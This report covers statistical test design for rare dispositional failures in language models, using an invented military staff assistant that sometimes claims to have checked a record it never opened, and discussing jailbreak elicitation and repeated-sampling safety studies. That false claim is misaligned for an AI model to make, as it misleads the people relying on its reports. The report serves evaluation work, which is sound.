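# Statistical test design for rare dispositional failures in open-ended language models

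## What is a rare dispositional failure, and what must a test show about it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. It learns to do this from a very large body of written examples, not from rules written by a programmer. People use such models to answer questions and draft documents, and increasingly as agents that also operate other software by opening files, querying databases and sending messages. An organization that wants to rely on a model will usually test it first. Statistical test design means deciding, before running any tests, which inputs to try, how many to try, and what conclusions each possible result would justify.

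A small test can detect many kinds of model error. If a model mistranslates one sentence in twenty, a few hundred sentences are enough to show it. The failures in this report are harder to test for because they occur only once in many thousands of uses. They still matter because people use the model millions of times.

### Tendency and ability

A dispositional failure is an unwanted behavior, such as deceiving a user or exceeding granted authority, that reflects a model's tendencies rather than a lack of ability. A model that gives the wrong total for a supply table because it cannot reliably add four hundred figures has failed for lack of ability. The failure is dispositional if a user asks the model to confirm a delivery date against the supply record, and it replies that it has checked the record and the date is right when it never opened the record. The model can open records and normally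 does, and even with the database down, it could have said that it had not checked.

The definition doesn't include motive, so a tester can compare the reply with the log of what the model opened without deciding whether the model in any sense meant to mislead. Some cases are still unclear because a model may lose track of which records it has opened during a long task. A false claim then looks more like poor memory than a tendency to misreport. Repeating the request in a short, simple form helps distinguish the two. If the false claims persist when the model can clearly keep track of the records, a tendency is the better explanation.

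Testers can expect failures of ability to become more common when they make the task harder, for example with longer sums or denser tables. They often have no similar way to make dispositional failures more common, because a request that produces a false claim may look much like thousands of others that don't.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, and later sections reuse it. A military headquarters runs a staff assistant, a language model with access to personnel and supply records, which handles 1,000,000 requests a year. Its failure is claiming to have checked a record that it did not check. The headquarters has decided that it can tolerate this in at most 1 in 100,000 requests. For now a trial, the unit that a grader marks as failure or no failure, is one request together with the reply to it. (The grader may be a person, a program or another model.)

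With 1,000,000 requests a year, a limit of 1 in 100,000 still allows about 10 false claims a year. If an assistant failed at exactly that rate and its failures were independent, the count would fall between 5 and 17 in roughly 19 years out of 20. Whether that is acceptable depends on the records. Ten unchecked leave balances are a nuisance, but ten unchecked ammunition certificates may be more serious. A headquarters that wanted no more than a 5% chance of even one false claim in a year would have to set its limit near 1 in 20 million.

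### Two sources of chance

The request that the assistant receives and the reply it gives both vary by chance. The officers might ask for a summary of a meeting or the status of a spare part, in countless wordings. The probability distribution over all the inputs and contexts that the system encounters in use is its operational profile. The reply varies because a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software ordinarily draws from those probabilities. The same request sent twice can therefore produce two different answers, one true and one false.

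Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, quantify this second kind of chance as an input's elicitation probability, which is the probability that an output sampled for that input shows the behavior. A tester can approximate it by sampling many replies to one request and taking the fraction that fail. Jones and colleagues found that many inputs have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, for instance below 0.01. This held even for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. A model may refuse a jailbreak almost every time but still give useful instructions for making a dangerous chemical if someone sends the prompt often enough. One clean reply is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to the same request again.

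The failure rate combines the two. Write D(x) for the share of use that consists of input x, and p(x) for the elicitation probability of x. Then

failure rate = Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x.

It is the average elicitation probability over the operational profile, which equals the probability that a trial drawn at random from that profile contains the failure.

An average failure rate can hide large differences between inputs. Suppose that 900,000 of the assistant's million yearly requests involve no record and never produce the failure. Another 99,900 are ordinary lookups, each with an elicitation probability of 1 in 20,000, for about 5 expected failures. The last 100 arrive while the record system is timing out, and each has a probability of 1 in 20, for another 5. The total is 10 in a million, right at the limit, and half of it comes from one request in ten thousand. A random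 sample of 500 requests would have only about a 5% chance of including any of the time-out requests. But a tester who had one of them and sampled 100 replies to it would almost certainly see a false claim, whereas 100 replies to an ordinary lookup would almost certainly contain none. Two assistants with the same failure rate can therefore need quite different tests, depending on whether the risk is concentrated in a few inputs or spread thinly over all of them.

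### What a clean test of 500 prompts leaves open

According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They stress that this difference in scale is a problem by itself. Even when test inputs come from exactly the same distribution as deployment inputs, a behavior can be absent from the test and appear in deployment because it has more chances to occur there.

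If trials are independent and each fails with probability r, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. If a staff assistant makes its false claim in 1 request out of 1,000, a hundred times the tolerable rate, the chance that 500 randomly drawn prompts all miss it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%.

| True failure rate | Expected failures in a year | Chance that 500 prompts show none |
|---|---|---|
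| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 (the limit) | 10 | 99.5% |

The bottom rows are worrying because an assistant at the limit and one ten times worse both pass nearly every time, so a clean result hardly helps to tell them apart. The test does catch the gross case in the top row, which is useful, but the headquarters asked about a different case.

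An upper confidence bound expresses this as a single figure, computed from test data by a procedure whose result falls below the true failure rate at most a stated share of the time, such as 5%. After 500 clean prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.6%, or 1 in 167. If the true rate were 0.6%, a test of 500 prompts would come out clean only 5 times in 100, and even less often if the rate were higher. A clean result is therefore evidence against rates above 0.6%, but it doesn't rule out lower ones. The staff assistant could still make up to about 6,000 false claims a year at a rate within this bound.

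The 0.6% is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. The same 500 clean prompts would give the same bound whether the true rate was zero or 1 in a million. The 95% means that, over many tests, at least 95% of the bounds calculated this way would be at or above the true rate. It is not the probability that this assistant's true rate, which is a fixed number, lies below 0.6%. To state that probability, a tester would have to assume how likely each possible failure rate was before the test. Two honest testers could make different assumptions and get different probabilities.

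The guarantee also applies only to this version of the model, as this grader scored it, on inputs drawn at random from this profile. If the officers start using the assistant for a new kind of request next spring, the bound does not cover those requests. The guarantee holds only if the tester reports the test whatever the outcome. If someone runs ten small tests and reports only the cleanest, the 5% error rate no longer holds.

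### Finding, estimating and demonstrating

"Testing for deception" can mean several jobs, and a result that completes one of them may be worthless for another.

If a tester wants to find a failure, one confirmed case is enough, and any method will do, including guesswork, deliberately awkward requests, or another model that writes thousands of prompts designed to trigger it. Suppose a team writes 500 devious prompts for the staff assistant and gets 30 false claims. The team now knows that the failure exists and roughly what triggers it, and the developer can start on a repair. But the 6% failure rate applies only to the team's prompts, which officers at the headquarters would seldom send, so it doesn't measure how often the assistant fails in ordinary use.

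Estimating the failure rate is a different task. A headquarters needs the estimate when it compares two versions of the assistant or decides how many clerks to assign to double-checking. For this, the trials must come from the operational profile, or from a distribution whose differences from it the tester can correct for. At a rate of 1 failure in 100,000, plain random sampling needs about a million trials, a full year of the assistant's work, to collect ten failures. Even then, a count of ten has a random error of about a third in either direction. With 500 trials and no failures, the obvious estimate of zero is not credible.

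A tester can demonstrate that the failure rate is below a limit without estimating the rate itself. Defense testers have long used the zero-failure test, which a system passes only if it completes a fixed number of trials without a failure. There must be enough trials that a system with a rate above the limit would seldom pass. As the table shows, 500 prompts are too few for a limit of 1 in 100,000, so no result from such a test could show the headquarters that the rate is below that limit. Failing the test also doesn't prove that the rate is above the limit, because an assistant somewhat better than the limit will still produce an occasional failure in a long test, and a single failure is enough to fail it.

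Much confusion comes from treating a failed search for a behavior as proof that the model lacks it. In the standard practice that Jones and colleagues describe, an evaluation flags a risk if any output shows the undesired behavior. That rule is sensible for finding failures, but when it finds none, the evidence supports only an upper bound on their rate, and often a loose one. If the testers picked the prompts by hand, the evidence does not support even a bound on the rate in use, because that requires a random sample of prompts from use.

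### What the Pentagon's test manual covers

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), effective December 9, sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which judges how they perform under realistic conditions. Parts of it would suit the staff assistant well. Testers are to hold an independent test dataset that represents operational use, shares no instance with the training data, and is never seen by the developers. They are also to measure how often the system performed unintended tasks, which comes close to a dispositional failure rate.

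The manual does not apply to the staff assistant, however. Its scope paragraph excludes generative AI, which includes language models, along with reinforcement learning and other advanced types. An update is planned for when test procedures for these types mature. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that carry the correct answer, such as images labeled by vehicle type. A tester of such a model can generally compare each output with a known label, but free text seldom has one.

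No revision had appeared by early May 2026. The department's index, *DoD Manuals & Publications*, lists the manual under its original date with no change number, and Washington Headquarters Services' list of new and changed issuances for January 16 to May 7, 2026 does not include it. The office responsible for the manual has also shrunk, from 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025 to 45 in January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

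Guidance for the earlier, developmental stage of testing has the same gap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) leaves the emerging issues of testing generative AI to future releases. According to the guidebook, traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because outputs are unpredictable and small changes in the input can alter them, and rapid configuration changes make it even harder to generalize from any particular test.

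The staff assistant is invented, but its setting is plausible. Organizations are already using generative AI before the procedures are in place. In July, Collins (2026) reported in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that the Pentagon had rolled out GenAI.mil, an enterprise-wide generative AI platform, and mandated its use.

Work on the missing procedures is under way. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says that section 1533 requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, was looking for a "harness" that could test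 any contractor's model consistently. According to Peck, the harness would score new models against mission-specific benchmarks as they come out, compare human-AI teams with humans or AI alone, and run adversarial prompts automatically. These functions would help measure ability and find failures. To demonstrate that a false claim occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests, the harness would also need a very large random sample of realistic requests.

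## How many clean trials does a reliability demonstration need?

A clean run of 500 prompts is far too short to show that the staff assistant makes a false claim in at most 1 request out of 100,000. Defense testers have a standard calculation for the required number of trials, which they normally use for hardware. It relates four numbers: the highest failure rate the buyer will accept, the confidence level, the number of trials, and the number of failures allowed in them. Once the buyer and the supplier agree on three of these, the calculation gives the fourth.

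Suppose an army wants 95% confidence that at most 1 in 100 signal flares in a batch will fail to light before it accepts the batch. It fires 299 flares picked at random and rejects the batch if any fail. This is called a zero-failure test. For the staff assistant, the same calculation gives 299,572 requests, or three to four months of its work.

### From a required rate to a number of trials

Let p be the highest acceptable failure rate and C the confidence level. A system that fails at exactly the rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants such a system to pass no more often than 1 − C, which is 5% of the time if C is 95%:

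(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. For the flares, that is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the army needs 299. A system with a rate above p would pass even less often, so the 5% covers every system that is worse than the limit.

| Highest acceptable rate | Clean trials at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
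|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 230,258 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, whereas making the limit on the failure rate ten times stricter takes ten times as many.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the formula for 95% confidence simplifies to n ≈ 3/p. Conversely, n clean trials give a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), but for 500 clean prompts both bounds are about 0.6%.

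A test with some failures also gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If k of n trials fail, the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance of occurring. One failure in 2,995 trials gives a bound of about 0.16%, or 1 in 630, compared with 0.1% for no failures.

### The risk of rejecting a good system

The 5% is the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a system that is no better than the limit. The producer's risk is the chance that a good system fails the test. A zero-failure test needs the fewest trials for a given consumer's risk, but its producer's risk is high.

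If the buyer's limit is 1 failure in 1,000 trials and a system's true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance that it fails at least once in 2,995 trials is 1 − 0.9999²⁹⁹⁵, or about 26%. The test would therefore reject about a quarter of systems whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit. A supplier who wanted a 95% chance of passing would need a system with a failure rate about 58 times lower than the limit.

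The usual remedy is to allow a failure or two and run a longer test. With one failure allowed, a system passes if it has either no failures or exactly one, so the condition becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

which at 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed (limit 1 in 1,000, 95% confidence) | Chance of rejecting a system ten times better | Chance of rejecting a system twice as good |
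|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 8% | 69% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 3% | 61% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 1% | 54% |

The last column shows that these tests often reject systems that meet the requirement without exceeding it by a wide margin. Even with three failures permitted, a system with half the maximum acceptable failure rate is more likely to fail the test than to pass it.

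For the staff assistant, allowing one failure would raise the count to about 474,000 requests. This allowance might not help much in practice, because a developer who sees a confirmed false claim will probably try to repair the model even if the test plan permits the failure, and the repaired model is a different system. Retesting also weakens the buyer's protection. If every repaired version still failed at exactly the limit, each would have a 5% chance of passing, and after 14 attempts it is more likely than not that at least one would have passed.

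### Stopping a test early

If a test allows three failures and the system fails four times in the first 500 trials, running the other 7,250 gives the tester little information useful for the decision. A sequential test avoids this waste by having the tester check the results after every trial and then accept the system, reject it, or continue testing.

The Department of Defense's *Handbook for Reliability Test Methods, Plans, and Environments* (1996), known as MIL-HDBK-781A, includes both sequential and fixed-duration test plans. It is guidance only, so a contractor doesn't have to comply with it even if a contract cites it as a requirement. The handbook covers equipment that runs continuously, so its plans use the mean time between failures, but sequential testing also works for separate trials.

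The tester chooses two failure rates. One is the limit, p₁, and the other is a better rate, p₀, at which the supplier can expect to pass. The ratio between them is the discrimination ratio. After n trials with k failures, the tester calculates how much more probable that record is at the limit than at the better rate:

L = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If the tester sets both risks at 5%, they reject the system once L reaches 19 (0.95/0.05) and accept it once L falls to 1/19. Between those values, the test continues.

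With a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a better rate of 1 in 10,000, each failure multiplies L by ten, and each clean trial lowers it by about 0.09%. A system with no failures passes after 3,270 trials. Each failure postpones acceptance by about 2,560 trials, and the test rejects a system that fails twice within roughly the first 1,850. A system at the better rate would need a little over 4,000 trials on average, compared with about 6,290 for a fixed test that holds both risks to 5%.

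Some sequential tests run long, especially when the true rate lies between the two that the tester chose. Test plans therefore cap the length, which is called truncation, and a sensible planner budgets for the maximum instead of the average. Sequential testing saves a useful number of trials, but the number needed is still large. For the staff assistant, with the better of the two rates set at 1 in a million, a test with no failures would still need about 327,000 requests.

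### Where testing alone runs out

Because the number of trials grows in proportion to 1/p, a strict enough limit makes the test impossible. Butler and Finelli worked this out at NASA for software such as flight controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They took a requirement of at most a 1-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour mission, which means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Running one copy until its first failure would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years. Stopping at the first failure also leaves large risks of a wrong decision, so a proper test would take even longer.

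Butler and Finelli also tried extrapolating with a reliability growth model, which describes how a system's failure rate changes as testers find and fix its faults. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 after one fix to about 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

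Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". He also addressed the subject with Lorenzo Strigini in 1993. Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to autonomous vehicles in 2016. If the limit for a driverless car is one death per 100 million miles, the rule of three calls for about 300 million miles without a death.

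The staff assistant is easier to test. Butler and Finelli made an exception for a system that receives few inputs in use and that testers can run much faster than real time. If each test input takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second in use needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives one input a day needs 1.32 years. The assistant's limit is a rate per request, and testers can send it many requests in parallel, so they can collect 299,572 replies in less than four months.

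Butler and Finelli added that a tester must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing the answer. This applies to language models too. A clerk who spent one minute comparing each reply with the log would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, to check the whole test.

Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that testers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and an organization that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Measurement seems worth attempting for the staff assistant at a limit of 1 in 100,000. The stricter limit of 1 in 20 million, which would make even one false claim in a year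 unlikely, would require about 60 million clean trials, or 60 years of the assistant's requests.

### What a clean benchmark proves

Most public safety benchmarks are much shorter than these tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean run of that length should change anyone's opinion of a model. It is a July preprint by a single author at APIsec Research Labs, a security firm.

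Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model, for example that it produces harmful output in 1 response out of 1,000 or in half as many. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result under the worse hypothesis divided by its probability under the better one. For 520 clean prompts it is

(0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

A ratio of 1 would mean that the result favored neither hypothesis. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the clean run would still give the worse one a probability of about 44% afterward.

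The same benchmark is much more informative about common harms. If the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is about 0.07, and the probability of the worse hypothesis falls from 50% to about 7%. Kaur finds that, at these rates, 138 clean prompts halve the odds of the worse hypothesis and 458 cut them to a tenth. Seven of the eight test suites in the preprint have at least the 299 prompts that a zero-failure test requires. This is a fair answer to critics who think safety benchmarks prove nothing, but only for harms common enough to show up in a few hundred prompts.

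Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the failure rate of one. A tester would need about 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version had halved a failure rate of 1 in 100.

Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains one failure. For 520 prompts, the two are equally strong evidence when the worse rate is about 1 in 750. When the worse rate is lower than that, the run with one failure is stronger evidence. If the question is whether the rate is 1 in 100,000 or half that, a single failure almost doubles the odds of the worse rate, while a clean run leaves them practically unchanged. At 1 in 100, Kaur calculates that the clean run is the stronger evidence by a factor of 1.4. At that rate, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so a run with only one also favors the lower rate, but less strongly than a clean run does.

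The preprint also claims that for some harms no feasible benchmark is long enough. With at most 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds of a failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, and the headquarters' limit is just below that rate. The mathematics is sound, and Kaur calls it elementary and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. But the 100,000-trial budget is an assumption, and about 139,000 trials would be enough at the headquarters' limit. The conclusion also depends on how the prompts are chosen, because a search that distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones well can get more evidence from each trial.

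Developers seldom publish enough data for others to do these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine developers' safety documents, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

### Sending the same prompt a hundred times

A benchmark usually sends each prompt once or a few times, which reveals little about how the replies vary. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrowed an idea from electronics, where engineers use heat or vibration to expose faults sooner. The study took 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 safety benchmark, and sent each one to four models 100 times.

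These runs used a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each piece of text. At 0 it picks the most probable piece, although replies can still vary in practice. Broadwater also collected 50 replies per prompt at a temperature of 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Another model, GPT-4o mini, graded the replies.

The most detailed results are for two small models at temperature 0, with 9,000 replies each.

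| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gibberish suggests a lack of ability, while failing to refuse a harmful request is closer to a dispositional failure. Gemma fails 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS if gibberish counts as a failure, and 11 times as often if it doesn't. A buyer and a supplier therefore have to agree on what counts as a failure before they discuss the number of trials.

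A tester can't assume that a higher sampling temperature will bring out rare failures sooner, as heat can in hardware testing. In a preliminary run on Gemma, failures rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0. In the main study, however, GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at 0 to about 3% at 0.8, and the other three models' rates hardly changed.

Broadwater argues that brief tests hide differences between models. With three replies per prompt, Gemma and GPT-OSS had nearly equal scores, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. But collecting three replies instead of a hundred should not change the average share of bad replies. Gemma's failure rates over 100 replies imply a score of about 0.88 on the same scale, so the number of replies probably doesn't fully explain its 0.978.

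A second account of the work, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), goes further and reports that failure rates rose with the number of samples. Repetition should not change the failure rate itself, but it is useful because it raises the chance of seeing at least one failure. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 2% has a 6% chance of producing a failure in three replies and an 87% chance in a hundred. In the second account, 82% of prompt-model pairs had no failure in three replies, which is weak evidence that those prompts are safe.

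Repeating the same prompts doesn't replace testing a broad sample of them, though. If all 9,000 replies from a model had been clean, the rule of three would have put the failure rate on those 90 prompts below about 1 in 3,000. The replies would have been much weaker evidence about other prompts. Even if the 90 had been a random sample of prompts from actual use, they could have shown only that no more than about 3% of such prompts fail readily.

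The study suggests that computing costs need not prevent a long test. Broadwater estimates that 50 replies to each of 225 prompts, including automated grading, would cost about $0.95 per model. At that price, the 299,572 trials for the staff assistant would cost about $25. A larger model that reads long supply records would cost far more, but the harder problem is making sure that the trials meet the formula's assumptions.

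### Four assumptions behind the number

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, the inputs represent actual use, the grader makes no mistakes and the system doesn't change. A headquarters testing a language model will struggle to meet any of these assumptions, though an army testing flares can come reasonably close to meeting all four.

Trials are independent if the result of one doesn't change how likely another is to fail. A thousand requests written from the same template may well pass or fail together, in which case they provide less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

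The army can draw its 299 flares from the batch it will use, but the headquarters can't sample next spring's requests, and a ready-made benchmark is a poor substitute. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries.

Anyone can see whether a flare has lit, but a grader can miss a false claim or flag an honest reply. If the grader misses half of all false claims, 299,572 clean trials support a limit of only 1 in 50,000. If it wrongly flags 1 honest reply in 10,000, an assistant that never made a false claim would still be marked as failing about 30 times in that many trials and be rejected.

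The system also has to stay the same from the first trial to the last day of use. A developer may replace the model within months, and the headquarters may rewrite the assistant's instructions or connect it to a new database. Strictly, the count then restarts from zero unless the tester can justify carrying over evidence from earlier versions.

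## Why do designed experiments and coverage measures struggle with free text?

A long run of random requests without a failure supports an upper bound on the staff assistant's overall failure rate, but it doesn't show which conditions make a false claim more likely. If the headquarters knew those conditions, it could fix them or warn officers about them. Defense testers usually look for such conditions with a designed experiment, in which they choose the conditions of every trial in advance so that they can separate each condition's effect afterward.

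In a designed experiment, the tester chooses which variables to set, called factors, and a few values for each, called levels. For a bomb, the factors might include altitude, speed and type of target. A model that accepts any text has no such natural list of factors, and when a failure almost never happens, the tester has few failures to compare across levels.

### How a factorial experiment works

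Suppose the headquarters suspects two factors: whether the record system is working or timing out, and whether the officer calls the request urgent. A full factorial design tests every combination of the factors' levels, which here means four combinations. The table shows invented results that fit the earlier example, in which 1 in 20 requests sent during a time-out produces a false claim.

| Expected false claims per 1,000 trials | Record system working | Record system timing out |
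|---|---|---|
| Request not urgent | about 0 | 10 |
| Request urgent | about 0 | 90 |

Urgency makes almost no difference while the record system works, but it adds 80 false claims per 1,000 during a time-out. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. A tester who started from the ordinary case and changed one factor at a time would see 0, 0 and 10 false claims per 1,000, and would never try the worst combination, urgency during a time-out.

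Factorial designs also save trials. Every trial is either urgent or not, and either during a time-out or not, so the tester can use all the trials for both comparisons. With more factors, the tester can save more trials by running only a balanced selection of the combinations, which is called a fractional factorial design. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used this design in training small language models. It tested five changes to a model, each either on or off, by running 16 of the 32 combinations with two random seeds each, and found that the largest gains mostly combined.

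Running only a fraction of the combinations in a design causes aliasing, which means that some effects can't be told apart. In the usual half of a five-factor design, an interaction between two factors looks the same as an interaction among the other three. Experimenters generally attribute the result to the two-factor interaction, on the grounds that interactions among more factors tend to be small.

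### Why defense testers adopted the method

The Pentagon had no standard methodology for testing military systems until 2010, according to *Implementing Design and Analysis of Experiments in the US Department of Defense* by IDA, a research center that advises the department. The heads of the operational test agencies had endorsed designed experiments a year earlier, in DOT&E's *Design of Experiments (DOE) in Test and Evaluation* (2009). DOT&E, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the operational tests of major systems and then sent the agencies *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments (DOE)* (2010).

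Live weapons tests are expensive, and designed experiments get more information from each one, as the defense acquisition magazine Defense AT&L (2012) stressed. They also guard against testing only the easy conditions by chance. Michael Gilmore, then the director of DOT&E, argued in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *DOT&E FY2014 Annual Report* that the methods give "rigorous and defensible coverage of the operational space".

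Adoption was uneven. In DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013), Gilmore told the Navy's test command he was concerned that it was not complying with the intent of the method. A month later he wrote to all the agencies about misunderstandings of statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. DoD's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) still requires a test plan to describe its factors and levels, its sample size and, where appropriate, its power and confidence.

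Designed experiments suit weapons testing partly because each run produces a measurement. A worked example in DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* uses 60 runs in which an aircraft carries a guided weapon without releasing it, and the main result is the average miss distance. Even a run with a small miss helps show whether one condition is worse than another. If testers were instead counting a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs, they would almost certainly see none in 60.

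### Too many factors to list

In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025) tries to apply this practice to language models. O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, groups the factors under users (including how they write their prompts), tasks, documents, the system and its answers. The factors she suggests include an officer's time pressure and jargon, and whether two documents contradict each other.

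O'Brien's tables contain 45 factors, which would give about 35 trillion combinations at only two levels each. This somewhat overstates the problem, because a few of the factors, such as whether the answer was successful, are results that a tester observes and can't set. But several entries cover many more than two possibilities. The entry for typing errors distinguishes three kinds of affected word and seven kinds of error, which makes 21 varieties even before counting the errors in the prompt. O'Brien warns that, even for a simple system that answers from a collection of documents, the factors will "quickly become infeasible to test", and she advises evaluators to set priorities.

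Priorities are hard to set for a rare failure because the tester may not know which factors matter. Even a very small experiment will expose the problem if the headquarters lists time-outs as a factor. But if nobody thinks of time-outs, the test environment will probably have a record system that always works, and no number of trials in it will reveal the effect. For a common failure, unexplained variation in the results of a pilot test would usually point to a missing factor, but a pilot with no failures has no such variation.

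O'Brien's survey is still useful for thinking of test questions. She recommends including enough questions whose correct answer is "no", questions built on a false assertion, and questions that the documents can't answer. Anyone testing the staff assistant would want all three, particularly the last, since an assistant that can't find a record could easily pretend that it did.

### Fifteen runs for 1.6 million combinations

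Suppose the headquarters cuts its list to 13 factors with three levels each. That still leaves 3¹³, or 1,594,323, combinations. Testing each combination once would take more trials than the number of requests the assistant receives in a year and a half.

Software testers' standard way to reduce such a number is to use a covering array, a set of runs in which every combination of levels of any two factors (or three, or more) appears at least once. Thirteen factors at three levels each form 78 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, for a total of 702. Each run includes 78 of these combinations, and 15 well-chosen runs can include all 702.

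Kuhn and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, have worked on this method for years. According to a NIST presentation (2016), software needs something other than a classical design because the result is only pass or fail, there are many parameters, and interactions determine which path the program takes. Covering arrays therefore give up the balance of a classical design, in which each combination appears equally often, and only ensure that each appears at least once.

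The evidence for covering arrays comes from records of real software faults. *Combinatorial Software Testing* in LogiGear Magazine reports that in one web server, a single value triggered about 40% of failures, two parameters together triggered another 30%, and nearly 90% involved three or fewer. No fault in the collected cases took seven parameters to trigger. If that pattern held everywhere, a modest array would expose most faults.

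But it would do so only if the faults appear reliably. JMP's *Covering Arrays*, part of the manual for a statistics program, describes the arrays as a tool for deterministic systems, in which the same input always gives the same result. Suppose a language model fails on one pair of settings, but only 1% of the time. That pair will typically appear in one or two of the 15 runs, so the chance that all 15 runs pass is 98% or 99%.

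The 15 runs also do little to identify the cause of a failure. In a deterministic program, a passing run rules out all 78 of its pairs as sufficient causes, so the tester can find the cause by elimination. When the trigger causes a failure only 1 time in 100, a passing run rules out almost nothing, and a failing run leaves all 78 pairs and every larger combination as candidates.

Repeating each run helps. If a pair triggers the failure 1% of the time, the tester must do each run 299 times, for a total of 4,485 trials, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from that pair. This is feasible and probably worth doing. But if the pair triggers the failure only 1 time in 10,000, the total rises to about 449,000 trials, and the calculation covers only pairs.

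Larger combinations matter because a dispositional failure may need several conditions at once. The assistant might make its false claim only if the record system times out, the officer asks it to confirm a date instead of looking one up, and a commander is waiting for the answer. Fifteen runs can include at most 15 of the 27 ways to set any three factors, and at most 15 of the 243 ways to set five. The number of runs needed to cover every combination grows quickly as the combinations get larger. SigmaZone's *Covering Arrays*, another software manual, gives 11 runs for all pairs of five three-level factors and 37 for all triples.

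Fractional factorial designs have trouble with the same kind of trigger. Suppose that false claims occur at a rate r when three two-level factors take one particular combination of settings, and never otherwise. The usual analysis then gives the three main effects, the three pairwise interactions and the three-way interaction the same size, r/4. Experimenters usually treat interactions among several factors as small, which would be wrong here.

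### Different wordings of the same condition

An urgent request for a delivery date during a time-out is a single combination in the design, but officers could write it in thousands of ways, and the elicitation probability may differ greatly between wordings. If the tester writes only one prompt for each combination, any difference in the results might come from the factors or from the wording.

The remedy is to write many prompts for each combination and treat wording as a source of random variation. Collecting more replies to the same prompt can't replace writing more prompts, as with Broadwater's 90 prompts.

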